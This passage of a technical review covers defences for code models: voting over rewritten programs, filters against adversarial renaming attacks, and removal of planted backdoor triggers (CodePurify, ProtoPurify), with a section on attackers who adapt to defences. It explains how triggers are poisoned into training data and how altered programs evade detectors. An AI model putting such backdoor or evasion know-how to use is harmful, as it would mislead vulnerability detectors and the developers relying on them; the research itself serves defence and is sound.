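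Hort and colleagues shared their results, so other researchers can look for such an error. Until someone does, the experiment is weak evidence against voting. The error would not affect the check of whether the transformations preserve a program's meaning, because that check does not depend on the models' predictions.

### Why CodeImprove could still gain on the same dataset

CodeImprove raised CodeBERT's accuracy on Devign by almost nine points. An error in the voting figures could explain their apparent conflict with this result. If those figures are correct, differences in design could still account for much of the gap.

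The most important difference is probably how each method chooses which answers to trust. Hort and colleagues combined all the versions of every function. CodeImprove changes a label only for a flagged function whose rewrite has a high enough validity score. That score depends on labelled examples, which a simple vote doesn't need. The weights in the weighted votes also came from labelled examples, but they were the same for every function and couldn't show whether a particular rewrite had worked.

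CodeImprove's rewrites are also more varied because it can combine up to 15 operators in one version, while most of the votes came from small changes made one at a time. The target models also differed, which may matter, although their starting accuracies were similar.

CodeImprove had no comparable check that its operators preserved a program's meaning, but this is unlikely to explain the gain. There is no particular reason why changing what a function does would help a model label the original correctly.

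A direct test would compare a majority vote over the rewrites CodeImprove generates for flagged functions with the label it chooses by validity score. If the vote were nearly as accurate, choosing rewrites by score would contribute little to the gain, but if it were much less accurate, choosing the right rewrite would matter more than having many.

### Averaging scores and choosing typical outputs

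In *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021) used equivalent versions in this way at test time for other tasks, with some success. Hort and colleagues nevertheless describe their later study as the first to do so. Wang, Yu and colleagues sampled three rewrites of each program, averaged the results for these and added the result for the original. This gave the original as much weight as the three rewrites together, which limits the harm from bad rewrites.

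In code search, test-time rewrites raised GraphCodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank from 0.696 to 0.710 without any change to its training. In clone detection, CodeBERT's F1 score stayed at 0.964. The largest effect was on finding other programs that solve the same contest problem. For this task, the full method also trained CodeBERT on rewritten programs and presented the training examples in order of difficulty. Removing the test-time rewrites lowered mean average precision, which rewards placing matching programs near the top of the results, from 92.91% to 87.21%. With test-time rewrites but no rewritten programs in training, the score was 90.79%, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on training on similar rewrites.

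Averaging may suit these tasks because they rank programs by a similarity score. A small improvement in the score can move a program up the list, whereas a classifier's label changes only if the probability crosses a threshold.

Generated code needs another way of combining answers, because two good outputs may not match exactly. *CCTEST* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed an incomplete program in up to nine ways, such as renaming a parameter or adding unused code, and asked a code completion system to finish each version. It discarded completions that differed too much from the rest and returned the one closest to the average. Across eight systems, including GitHub Copilot, the BLEU score rose by an average of 40% and a measure of edit similarity by 67%. Both measures compare a completion with reference text and don't test whether the completed program works.

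### Several versions with large language models

*ReMind* (Gao, Peng and Ren, 2025) has language models predict a program's output without running it. The model writes variants of the program and traces the original and the variants step by step. A separate component, the Inspector, compares the traces with each program's control-flow graph, a map of the order in which its statements can run, and points out mistakes for the model to fix. The table shows the percentage of contest programs from LiveCodeBench for which each model predicted every test output correctly. The models had written the programs themselves.

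| Model | Original only | With variants | With Inspector | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.1 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 54.9 | 58.0 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3 | 64.6 | 67.1 | 78.7 |
| o1, low effort | 61.6 | 65.8 | 68.9 | 74.4 |
| o1, high effort | 64.0 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 80.8 |

Variants helped every model, but the Inspector helped more, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Disagreement between versions seems most useful when something can check which trace is wrong. Such a check also makes faulty rewrites less of a problem. A variant that changes the program's behaviour may add a wrong answer to a vote, but ReMind treats the resulting disagreement as a clue to code that the model handles poorly.

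In *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also use equivalent versions as a check. Their system generates summaries and test cases to guide a language model that translates code into another programming language. Before the translation starts, it uses rewritten versions of the source code to remove unreliable summaries and test cases.

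Other researchers look for voters that differ more than rewrites do. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that different models, and even copies of one model saved at different stages of training, catch different vulnerabilities. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) combines classifiers trained on source code, syntax trees and control-flow graphs, because the classifiers were better at different types of vulnerability. Both approaches need several trained models, so they go beyond adapting the input to one deployed model.

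Voting over rewrites doesn't necessarily work better with more capable models. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task. Their average success rate fell from 32.8% on original codebases to 20.4% on transformed ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex, success fell from 63.3% to 49.7% with six artificial transformations and to 36.8% with ones taken from real development work. In an equal vote, the less accurate answers on rewrites could outvote the more accurate answer on the original. Giving the original extra weight would reduce this risk, and testing on labelled examples would show whether the vote beats the original alone.

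## Cleaning inputs altered by an attacker

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but an attacker alters a program to make the model mislabel it. For example, a contributor to an open-source project might want a vulnerability detector to label a flawed function as safe. The altered program, called an adversarial example, still has to work, so attackers make the same kinds of changes used in input adaptation, such as renaming variables or adding code that never runs. Obfuscated code, which hides its meaning from human readers, is a separate problem.

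Attackers start from a program that the model labels correctly, so an adversarial example x usually has at least one rewrite in E(x) that corrects the error, namely the original program. An ordinary error may have no such rewrite. However, an attacker can also study a defence and choose an alteration that gets past it.

*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model, from poisoning attacks, which tamper with the model's training. Cleaning the input can help against both.

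### Filtering names in front of an unchanged model

In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) attacked code2vec, a model that predicts a Java method's name from its body. In one sorting method, renaming a variable changed the prediction from "sort" to "contains". When the attack could rename one variable per method, code2vec still gave the correct name for only 6% of the methods it had originally got right.

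They then placed a filter g in front of the model f, so that the system computes f(g(x)). The simplest filter replaces every variable name with a token that means "unknown". Renaming a variable then has no effect on the model, but the model also loses the information in names the attacker did not change.

A more selective filter, Outlier Detection, replaces at most one name. The model represents each name as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Let S be the set of identifiers and literal values in the method. For each variable z, the filter computes

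d(z) = ‖ (sum of the vectors of all other members of S) / |S| − vec(z) ‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. If the largest d(z) is above a threshold, the filter replaces that variable's name with the unknown token. Otherwise, it leaves the method alone.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers and a method contained variables at (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (4, 1). For the last variable, the other three vectors add up to (3, 3), and dividing by 4 gives (0.75, 0.75). That point is about 3.26 from (4, 1), and the other three variables have smaller distances. Yefet and colleagues chose a threshold of 2.7, so the filter would replace the last variable's name.

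The table compares the two filters with two defences that require retraining. Adversarial training uses altered programs alongside the originals. The last two columns give the percentage of methods for which the model kept its correct answer under attack.

| Defence | F1 on unaltered code | One variable renamed | Unused variable added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0 | 22.8 |
| All names replaced | 80.0 | 100 | 100 |
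| Outlier name replaced | 97.9 | 74.4 | 96.7 |
| Retrained without names | 90.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8 | 99.3 |

Outlier Detection lowered F1 by about two points and stopped most attacks. It did better than adversarial training against renaming. A lower threshold would stop more attacks but also remove more names that no attacker had changed. F1 starts at 100 because Yefet and colleagues tested only methods that the model already got right. The scores therefore measure how much each defence damages correct predictions, but not whether it also corrects errors the model makes without an attack.

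When the attack aimed for a particular wrong answer, protection varied widely with the answer chosen. With "mergeFrom" as the target, the share of attacks that failed rose from 10.4% to almost 100%. With "load", it rose only from 55.7% to 60.3%. This is likely because the filter catches names that look out of place, and an attack can cause some wrong answers using names that fit in. The test also favored the filter, because the attack altered only one variable and the filter can remove one.

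### CodeDenoise on adversarial examples

CodeDenoise proposes a new name instead of an unknown token. Tian and colleagues ran a preliminary test with the three defect prediction models against ALERT, an attack that chooses replacement names to suit their context. CodeDenoise identified 90.59% of the adversarial examples and, in their words, "successfully denoises 56.17% of them". If "them" means only the identified examples, it restored 50.9% of the total rather than 56.17%. Either figure is more than twice the 21.12% of ordinary mispredictions that CodeDenoise corrected on the same task.

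Better detection explains only part of the difference, and the rewriting step must also have worked better on adversarial examples. When Tian and colleagues gave CodeDenoise a perfect detector, it corrected 40.67% of ordinary mispredictions, whereas it restored at least 56.17% of the adversarial examples it identified.

One reason is that ALERT and CodeDenoise both change only names, so some renaming is certain to restore the correct label. An ordinary error may depend on the program's structure or on something the model never learned. The test also leaves out programs whose labels ALERT couldn't change, so it contains only programs for which names matter.

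The detection rate may be high because attacks commonly stop searching as soon as the label changes, which can leave the wrong label only slightly ahead of the right one. Random renames could then easily restore the right label. If the attack needed several new names to change the label, replacing any one of them might be enough to change it back, which would suit a detector that renames one variable per copy. This explanation is a guess, because Tian and colleagues do not report how far ahead the wrong labels were.

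### Judging whether names look natural

People can often spot an altered program because its names make little sense. Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, use a language model to make the same judgement. They built their system, EP-Shield, in four steps:

1. Run four renaming attacks (ALERT, Beam-Attack, MHM and WIR) on CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeGPT, another pre-trained code model. Keep the altered programs that fooled them, which came to over 50,000.
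2. Ask GPT-4 to score how natural the names in each program are, from 1 to 5, and to explain the score. It considers whether each name fits its role and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it.
3. Ask GPT-4 to replace the suspicious names. Keep the rewrites that restore the attacked model's answer, about 46,000 in all.
4. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller language model, on the scores and the rewrites.

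In use, EP-Shield first scores a program. If the score is at or below a threshold, EP-Shield rewrites the program's names and passes the result to the target model.

Mu, Xu and colleagues tested EP-Shield on vulnerability detection, summarisation and clone detection. They compared it with using GPT-4 to rewrite the inputs and with adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the target model further on altered programs. The table gives the percentage of attacks on CodeBERT that each defence undid, across all four attack methods.

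| Task | Adversarial fine-tuning | GPT-4 | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 89.3 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Vulnerability detection | 92.2 | 98.2 | 95.9 |
| Summarisation | 74.7 | 92.0 | 91.1 |

The gap between adversarial fine-tuning and EP-Shield was largest for CodeGPT on clone detection, where adversarial fine-tuning undid 20.8% of attacks and EP-Shield undid 98.2%. For PLBART on vulnerability detection, adversarial fine-tuning undid 87.5% and EP-Shield 87.2%, which is nearly equal. On clone detection, the Qwen model undid between 64% and 81% of attacks before EP-Shield's own fine-tuning and over 95% afterwards.

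These rates appear to describe the rewriting step alone, applied to programs already known to be altered. In practice, the scoring step must first flag a program as altered, and it will miss some. Mu, Xu and colleagues suggest a threshold of 2, but for Beam-Attack on PLBART's summaries, GPT-4 gave only 53% of the altered programs a score of 2 or lower. GPT-4 also had an easier job than a deployed judge would, because it was told that somebody had replaced names in the program and could see the original alongside.

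The test programs may also be too easy. The paper describes testing on half of the rewriting dataset, which kept only programs that GPT-4 had managed to repair. GPT-4 should then score close to 100%, but it often scored less, so the test may have used the unfiltered programs. If it used the filtered ones, the rates for EP-Shield are too high.

At a threshold of 2, the judge also flagged 6.1% of unaltered programs in clone detection, 9.5% in summarisation and 3.9% in vulnerability detection. At a threshold of 3, these rates rose to 15.4%, 16.8% and 7.3%. If 10 of 1,000 programs in clone detection were adversarial and the judge caught 8 of them at a threshold of 2, it would also flag about 60 unaltered programs. Rewriting the names in them might do no harm, but Mu, Xu and colleagues do not report how often this turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

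One example of a recovered summary is for a Java method called `float4`, which turns four bytes into a floating-point number. The attack renamed the method to `f256` and one parameter from `d` to `j`. The model's summary changed from "Calculate a float floating point number" to "Calculate the F256 value of two bits", and its BLEU-4 score fell from 25.28 to 0. EP-Shield then renamed the method to `calculateFloat` and called the parameters `byte1` through `byte4`. The new summary was "Calculate a float from four bytes", which scored 27.16, slightly higher than the summary of the original code.

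EP-Shield thus gave variables more descriptive names than the original programmer had, including variables that the attack hadn't touched. The renaming is consistent in this example, but because EP-Shield rewrites the whole program, it could miss an occurrence of a name or change other code by accident. A parser-based renaming tool would avoid such mistakes by applying names proposed by the language model to every occurrence.

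Mu, Xu and colleagues also tested EP-Shield against RNNS, an attack that was not used in its training. On vulnerability detection, EP-Shield undid 99.5% of these attacks for CodeBERT, 97.3% for CodeGPT and 87.3% for PLBART. On authorship attribution, a task that was also not used in its training, it undid only 69% to 77% of attacks on CodeBERT, as one would expect if conventional names erase some of an author's personal style.

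### Removing a planted trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger, such as a particular unused statement, and gives them all the same chosen label. The model learns to output that label whenever the trigger is present. It behaves normally on other programs, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. Although the model remains compromised, an engineer can still stop the attack from affecting its output by removing the trigger from each input.

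Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodePurify*, look for the trigger by hiding parts of the program and watching the model's confidence:

1. Mask each identifier in turn, everywhere it occurs. Then mask each statement in turn, leaving its keywords in place.
2. For each masked version i, compute a suspicion score Iᵢ, the absolute change in the probability of the original label.
3. Use the softmax function to convert the scores into shares Pᵢ that add up to 1, and compute the entropy H of these shares.
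4. If H is below a threshold t, treat the program as triggered and the part with the highest score as the trigger. Otherwise, keep the original answer.
5. Have CodeBERT fill in the masked part with something ordinary, and run the target model on the result.

In a triggered program, the label depends almost entirely on one part, so one score is much higher than the rest and the entropy is low. Clean programs have higher entropy because the label depends on many parts, which makes the scores more even.

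The published formula barely captures this difference. A triggered program with five parts, one with a suspicion score of 0.68 and four with 0.02, has an entropy of 1.57, while a clean program with five equal scores has an entropy of 1.61. The scores are changes in probability between 0 and 1, so softmax turns them into nearly equal shares. With only two parts, the entropy can't fall below about 0.58, and this minimum rises with the number of parts. Yet Mu, Wang and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.1 if no clean examples are available to set it. By the formula, CodePurify would then never flag a program with more than one part.

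They also report that accuracy on clean programs rises as t increases. Under the rule in step 4, a higher threshold flags more programs, so accuracy should fall if anything. The experimental software presumably computes the entropy or the threshold differently. A simple alternative is to divide each score by the total, Pᵢ = Iᵢ / (I₁ + I₂ + …). The triggered program above would then have an entropy of 0.48, and the clean one would stay at 1.61. Anyone reimplementing the method should set the threshold using clean programs and account for program length.

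Mu, Wang and colleagues tested CodePurify on vulnerability detection (using the Devign functions), clone detection and program repair, in which the model rewrites faulty code. They planted four types of trigger in 1% or 5% of the training examples. The attack success rate is the percentage of programs containing a trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. "Best rival" is whichever of four other defences was most effective on average. The last two columns give accuracy on clean programs, or BLEU for program repair.

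| Task and model | Attack success, no defence | Best rival | CodePurify | Clean, no defence | Clean, CodePurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection, CodeBERT | 99.9 | 63.8 | 44.2 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| Vulnerability detection, CodeT5 | 99.1 | 64.2 | 4.3 | 60.5 | 59.6 |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100 | 57.3 | 18.0 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100 | 57.3 | 16.9 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
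| Program repair, CodeBERT | 99.5 | 14.6 | 2.4 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Program repair, CodeT5 | 99.0 | 14.7 | 2.6 | 83.6 | 83.5 |

In the vulnerability detection test, every function with a trigger was vulnerable, and the attacker's chosen label was "not vulnerable". A function therefore counts as a successful attack if the model labels it "not vulnerable" after CodePurify has removed the trigger, even if the model would have missed the vulnerability anyway. Some of CodeBERT's 44.2% attack success rate is probably due to ordinary errors.

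CodeT5's 4.3% has the opposite problem. It means the model called about 96% of the cleaned-up functions vulnerable, although its accuracy on clean data was only about 60%. To catch 96% of vulnerabilities in ordinary code at that accuracy, it would also have to call about 69% of non-vulnerable functions vulnerable. Either CodeT5 was that prone to false alarms, or the replacement text pushed its answers towards "vulnerable". Because there are only two labels, both would look like a successful defence. Adding triggers to non-vulnerable functions wouldn't help, because their correct label is already the one the attacker wants. It would be better to compare the model's answers on the cleaned-up functions with its answers on the same functions before anyone added the trigger.

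In program repair, the attacker's target output was code with an infinite loop. The attack's low success rates mean that the model rarely produced this code, but they don't measure whether it correctly repaired the programs containing the trigger.

Leaving clean programs alone matters here too. When Mu, Wang and colleagues removed the entropy check and replaced the most suspicious part of every program, the defence improved slightly, but the BLEU score for program repair on clean programs fell by 25% for CodeBERT and 32% for CodeT5. Unlike careful renaming, replacing a statement can change what a program does. This is harmless if the statement is an unused trigger, but a false alarm may remove part of the actual program. Masking only identifiers would avoid this risk but was much less effective against triggers made of unused code. The full method took 0.21 seconds per function on vulnerability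 detection, compared with 0.01 without a defence.

### Attackers who know the defence

All these filters look for signs that current attacks happen to leave. An attacker who knows about a filter can look for an alteration that passes it and still misleads the model. For example, a misleading name could fit its context, and a backdoor could depend on several parts of a program so that no single part stands out.

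None of the four defences for code was tested against such an attacker. Yefet and colleagues explicitly assume that their attacker has access to the model but not to the filter. The RNNS attack was new to EP-Shield but was not designed to evade it. Mu, Xu and colleagues suggest using their naturalness score as a constraint on future attacks, which would produce altered programs that their own judge is less likely to flag.

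Simple filters may fail once attackers plan for them. Yang and colleagues describe two backdoor attacks that got past static-analysis filters, which flag unused code and odd names. They also report high false positive rates for detectors that flag unusual internal representations of code.

*Plato's Form* (2026) presents ProtoPurify, which removes backdoors from language models by cleaning the model instead of its inputs. The tests included an attacker who knew the method, but not the exact pattern it removes, and who strengthened the backdoor in advance to survive it. ProtoPurify still reduced attack success to an average of 8.6% on one text classification dataset and 11.1% on another. Strengthening the backdoor further made the model so inaccurate on ordinary text that the attack would be easy to notice.

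*TARO* (2026) describes a method that cleans altered images before classification, and tests the method against attacks adapted to it. It also criticises defences that learn from generated adversarial examples, because these defences depend on the attacks used in training. The same concern applies to EP-Shield, which learned from four renaming attacks.

A comparable test for code could use existing attacks, since some need only the model's outputs and could be run against f(g(x)) instead of f. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Mu, Xu and colleagues note that ALERT queries CodeBERT more than 2,000 times on average to alter one program in clone detection. With EP-Shield in front of CodeBERT, each query would also require running a 7-billion-parameter model, which would slow down attackers as well as testers.

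## Normalising and rewriting code for large language models

Researchers tested CodeDenoise and CodeImprove on small models, such as CodeBERT, fine-tuned for each task. Many programmers now ask large language models about code instead. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that confidence measures were weak on two models with 7 billion parameters, but they measured the benefit of rewriting only on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Rewriting can help a larger model only if its answers still depend on how a program is written.

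### How much names still matter

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested models' understanding of programs by asking what short Python functions from the CruxEval benchmark return for given inputs. They replaced every identifier with one drawn at random from 50 popular Python projects, and ran the renamed functions to check that the outputs stayed the same. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 75.8% for GPT-5.2, from 97.2% to 93.9% for GPT-5 Nano, and from 99.2% to 98.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Eleven smaller open models lost between 1 and 7 percentage points.

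Other changes lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy nearly as much as changing names did, so its apparent dependence on names may have another cause. Its accuracy was 76.4% after structural rewrites, such as swapping operands or adding unused code, and 79.6% when Spiess and colleagues changed only the inputs. It was 76.2% when they kept the original code and inputs but added instructions about data types and errors to the prompt. All four tests, including the one with changed names, differed from the published benchmark, and GPT-5.2 scored between 75% and 80% on each. It may have memorised many of the benchmark's answers, although the experiments don't test this directly. If it did, giving the code better names would not recover the lost accuracy.

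Results for smaller models also vary between benchmarks. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) asked models whether a statement about a Java program's result was true or false. Renaming identifiers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 76.5% to 40.2% on one benchmark and from 83.1% to 74.5% on another. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model probably often gave no usable answer on the first benchmark.

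Names matter more when the question is about a program's purpose. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that removing informative names lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in summarising classes from 87.3% to 58.7%, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7% to 76.7%. Accuracy in summarising single methods fell by about 9 to 12 points. Removing names had less effect on summaries of contest programs, because the models could often recognise the algorithm from its structure.

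Shen and colleagues compared missing names with misleading ones in two tasks. In the first, a model decided whether a description matched a function. In the second, it chose between the right description and the description of the unrelated function that had supplied the misleading names. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
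| Match one description | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Match one description | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Match one description | LLaMA3-70B | 94.0 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Choose between two | GPT-4o-mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |
| Choose between two | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| Choose between two | LLaMA3-70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |

When choosing between two descriptions, the models did almost as well with placeholder names as with the original ones, because the code itself contained enough information. Even so, misleading names lowered their scores by 20 to 25 points.

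These three models are well behind the current leaders, but newer models are sensitive to rewriting too. In the test of agents described earlier, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol found fewer vulnerabilities in transformed codebases.

### One standard form for every program

Normalisation brings every program to a standard form before the model reads it. If N is the normaliser, N(x) should behave like x, and

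N(x) = N(y)

whenever x and y differ only in details that N removes, such as names or comments. The model then receives the same text for both programs, so it can't give different answers because of those details. This needs no misprediction detector and no search. However, it guarantees only consistency, and a model that was right about one version may now be wrong about both.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, built a normaliser for Python that works as follows:

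1. Parse the program into a syntax tree, which records its structure.
2. Remove comments, type annotations and docstrings (the descriptions that programmers put at the start of functions).
3. Rename parameters, local variables and nested functions to `v0`, `v1` and so on.
4. Print the tree as code again, which also standardises the layout.

Applied to the bubble sort from the introduction, this gives:

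```python
def f(v0):
    for v1 in range(len(v0)):
        for v2 in range(len(v0) - 1 - v1):
            if v0[v2] > v0[v2 + 1]:
                v0[v2], v0[v2 + 1] = (v0[v2 + 1], v0[v2])
```

The result is the same whether the outer counter was called `a1_selection` or `count`. The version with a `while` loop would still look different, because this normaliser does not rewrite loops.

The normaliser must not rename anything that code elsewhere refers to. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore kept the names of top-level functions and classes, imported names, Python's built-in names, attributes and text strings. They still had to fix two bugs. An early version failed to rename nested functions and the parameters of lambdas, which are small unnamed functions. A later one broke imports inside function bodies, which create local names, such as `math`, that a renaming tool can easily wrongly treat as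 ordinary variables. After each fix, they repeated the model judgements whose code had changed, 309 of 4,111 the first time and 58 of 5,396 the second.

They then ran the benchmark's tests on solutions written by five models, and the same solutions passed before and after normalisation. But these solutions were short and self-contained, and normalising larger programs brings other risks. Renaming the parameter `a` breaks any caller that passes it by name, as in `f(a=[3, 1, 2])`. Some Python libraries also read type annotations at run time, so removing the annotations can change what a program does.

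Barkhordar and Thapa used the normaliser to test whether models can still guess who wrote a program once its surface features are gone. The normaliser removes all these features at once, so the test can't show which ones a model relied on. GPT-5 picked its own solution over one by Grok 4 Fast in 81.9% of pairs before normalisation and 45.2% afterwards (guessing would give 50%). When asked which of two solutions was better, Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own to DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time before normalisation and 47.8% afterwards. When only one original solution had a docstring, Claude Haiku chose that one 84% of the time, although the prompt told it to ignore docstrings unless they affected correctness.

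So documentation and other surface features can affect a model's judgement of code, and normalisation can remove much of that effect. The study did not test whether normalisation makes answers about code more accurate. Normalisation also leaves some traces of style, since a trained classifier still distinguished GPT-5's normalised code from that of other models 93% to 96% of the time.

The results for placeholders give a better idea of the effect on accuracy, because replacing names is a large part of normalisation. For GPT-4o-mini in the first matching task, placeholders cost about 8.5 points compared with the original names but gain about 11.8 compared with misleading ones. If a share p of programs has misleading names, normalising everything helps when

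11.8 × p > 8.5 × (1 − p),

or when p is above about 42%. The same calculation gives about 30% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 27% for LLaMA3-70B. Few codebases are likely to have that many misleading names, so normalising every program would probably lower accuracy on this task. In the task with two descriptions, placeholders cost almost nothing, and even a few programs with misleading names would justify using them.

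In code completion, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 89.4% of programs correctly with placeholders, up from 86.2% without them, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 88.2% to 83.9%. An engineer would therefore have to test normalisation separately for each model and task.

### Supplying names instead of removing them

The opposite strategy is to add information. A language model first gives the program descriptive names or undoes obfuscation, and then the same model or another one answers the question. EP-Shield, the system from *Evaluate-and-Purify*, does this for programs that an attacker has altered. Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues (2025) describe CASCADE, Google's JavaScript deobfuscator, which uses a language model. But a deobfuscator that helps human analysts may not improve another model's answers, so that effect must be tested separately.

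Descriptive names can help a model by linking the code to a known algorithm. Rong and colleagues describe a Java program with a method called `binomialCoefficient`, which counts the ways to choose k items from n. The model recognised the name, applied the usual formula and correctly predicted an output of 3. When they obfuscated the program, the model worked through the conditions and the loop step by step and reached the same answer.

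Recalling the formula is quicker, but it gives the wrong answer if the code doesn't follow the formula. Consider this invented Python version:

```python
def binomial_coefficient(n, k):
    result = 1
    for i in range(k - 1):
        result = result * (n - i) // (i + 1)
    return result
```

The loop should run k times but runs only k − 1 times. For n = 5 and k = 2, the formula gives 10, but the function returns 5. A model that relies on the function's name will predict 10, while one that traces the loop will predict 5. Renaming the function to `f` would remove one cue to use the formula.

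The descriptive name is useful for a summary even here, because it tells the reader what the function is for. It also helps with finding this bug, since returning 5 is wrong only if the function is supposed to compute a binomial coefficient, and without the name the unusual calculation looks possibly intentional. Other flaws, such as writing past the end of an array, are visible without knowing the function's purpose. Removing names is therefore most promising for questions about what code does, and riskier for questions about what it should do.

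Memorised solutions can cause similar errors when a model writes code. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examined 52 cases in which a change to the prompt turned a wrong answer from Qwen-7B into a right one. The researchers concluded that in 14 of them, new variable names had stopped the model from recalling a memorised wrong solution. Because they looked only at improvements, the figures don't show how often renaming did harm.

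A language model guesses a name from the code, so the name adds no new facts about the program. It can help if the first call uncovers something that the second would otherwise miss. But a model might easily name the faulty function above `binomial_coefficient`, which would make the second call more likely to overlook the missing step.

Wrong names already in the code can also remain after rewriting. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed obfuscated code. Even roughly correct names can lead to lower scores than placeholders. In the code completion test by Shen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.4% when similar names replaced the originals and 83.9% when placeholders did.

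Adding facts computed from the program may be safer. In *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025), random names lowered a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's score for summaries by 15.2%. When the model also received a graph of the program's structure, the score fell by only 0.3%. Another language model graded the summaries, so the scores depend partly on its judgement.

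### Restoring protected code

Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, tested whether models translate obfuscated code better after first trying to restore it. Seven models translated short programs from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript into Python. Each model received the original code, an obfuscated version, and its own attempt at restoring the obfuscated version. The five obfuscation methods included renaming, adding branches that never run, and CodeCipher, which learns changes meant to make language models fail.

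The first three columns of figures in this table show the percentage of translations that passed all their tests. The last column is a check on the third and is explained below the table.

| Model | Original | Obfuscated | Restored | Restored, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5 | 73.0 | 60.7 | 66.1 |
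| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8 | 59.6 | 61.8 | 66.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1 | 48.9 | 41.0 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9 | 67.2 | 56.5 | 62.1 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8 | 15.2 | 3.8 | 6.4 |

By the published figures, restoring the code lowered accuracy for six of the seven models. Wen and colleagues also report how often restored code led to a correct translation, depending on whether the model had already succeeded with the obfuscated code. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 91.6% after a success and 76.2% after a failure. Its overall accuracy on restored code should then be

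0.900 × 91.6% + 0.100 × 76.2% ≈ 90.1%,

not 86.8%. The last column repeats this calculation for every model, and all seven results are higher than the published ones. The two sets of figures may cover different programs. By the recalculated figures, only three models clearly lose accuracy, GPT-4.1 and CodeLlama-7B barely change, and the two Qwen models gain. Either way, restoring every program did little for the two strongest models and seriously harmed some of the weaker ones.

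Wen and colleagues also report a "net effect" of +61.4 points for GPT-4.1, which is the share of failures that restoration repairs minus the share of successes it spoils. This figure is misleading because GPT-4.1 had far more successes than failures, so the two shares are of very different totals. Correction and mis-correction rates need the same care, as the introduction showed.

Restoration would be more useful after a failure. If tests could identify every wrong translation, GPT-4.1 could translate the obfuscated code first and restore it only when the tests failed. Its accuracy would then be about 90.0 + 0.100 × 76.2, or 97.6%, higher than on the original code. Some of this gain would come from having a second attempt. Wen and colleagues recommend this order but did not build a system that uses it. The order suits translation because running the translated code can reveal an error. Vulnerability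 labels cannot be checked this way, so a system that predicts them would need a misprediction detector.

In one of the study's examples, obfuscation had renamed `low`, `high` and `mid` in a binary search to `a`, `b` and `c`, and GPT-4.1 got the loop condition wrong when translating the program. It translated the program correctly once the original names were restored. In another example, a Java program that summed an array, the restoring model also changed the loop's limit from `arr.length` to `arr.length - 1`, which changed the program's behaviour. Having the model only propose names and a parser apply them would avoid this error, as it would for EP-Shield.

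Names may matter more in practice than they did in this test. The instructions gave each model a name for the Python function, which could reveal its purpose even when the source code was obfuscated. Wen and colleagues also tested only short functions from a well-known benchmark.

None of the studies here tests whether normalising or renaming ordinary code reduces the errors of a current frontier model. GPT-4.1, from 2025, is the strongest model in the restoration experiment, and the tests of newer models measure how much rewriting harms their performance. The studies also do not measure whether names supplied by a language model improve vulnerability detection or summaries.

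### Changing attention instead of the input

Rong and colleagues leave the obfuscated code as it is and change how the model reads it. Their system, CodeSteer, uses program analysis to find the parts of the code that depend on the input and also affect the output. If R⁺ is everything the input can influence and R⁻ is everything that can influence the output, the relevant part is

R⁺ ∩ R⁻.

CodeSteer gives each token k a relevance weight pₖ based on this analysis. While the model writes its answer, CodeSteer changes each attention weight Aₖ to

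A′ₖ = Aₖ(pₖ + ε)^β / Σⱼ Aⱼ(pⱼ + ε)^β,

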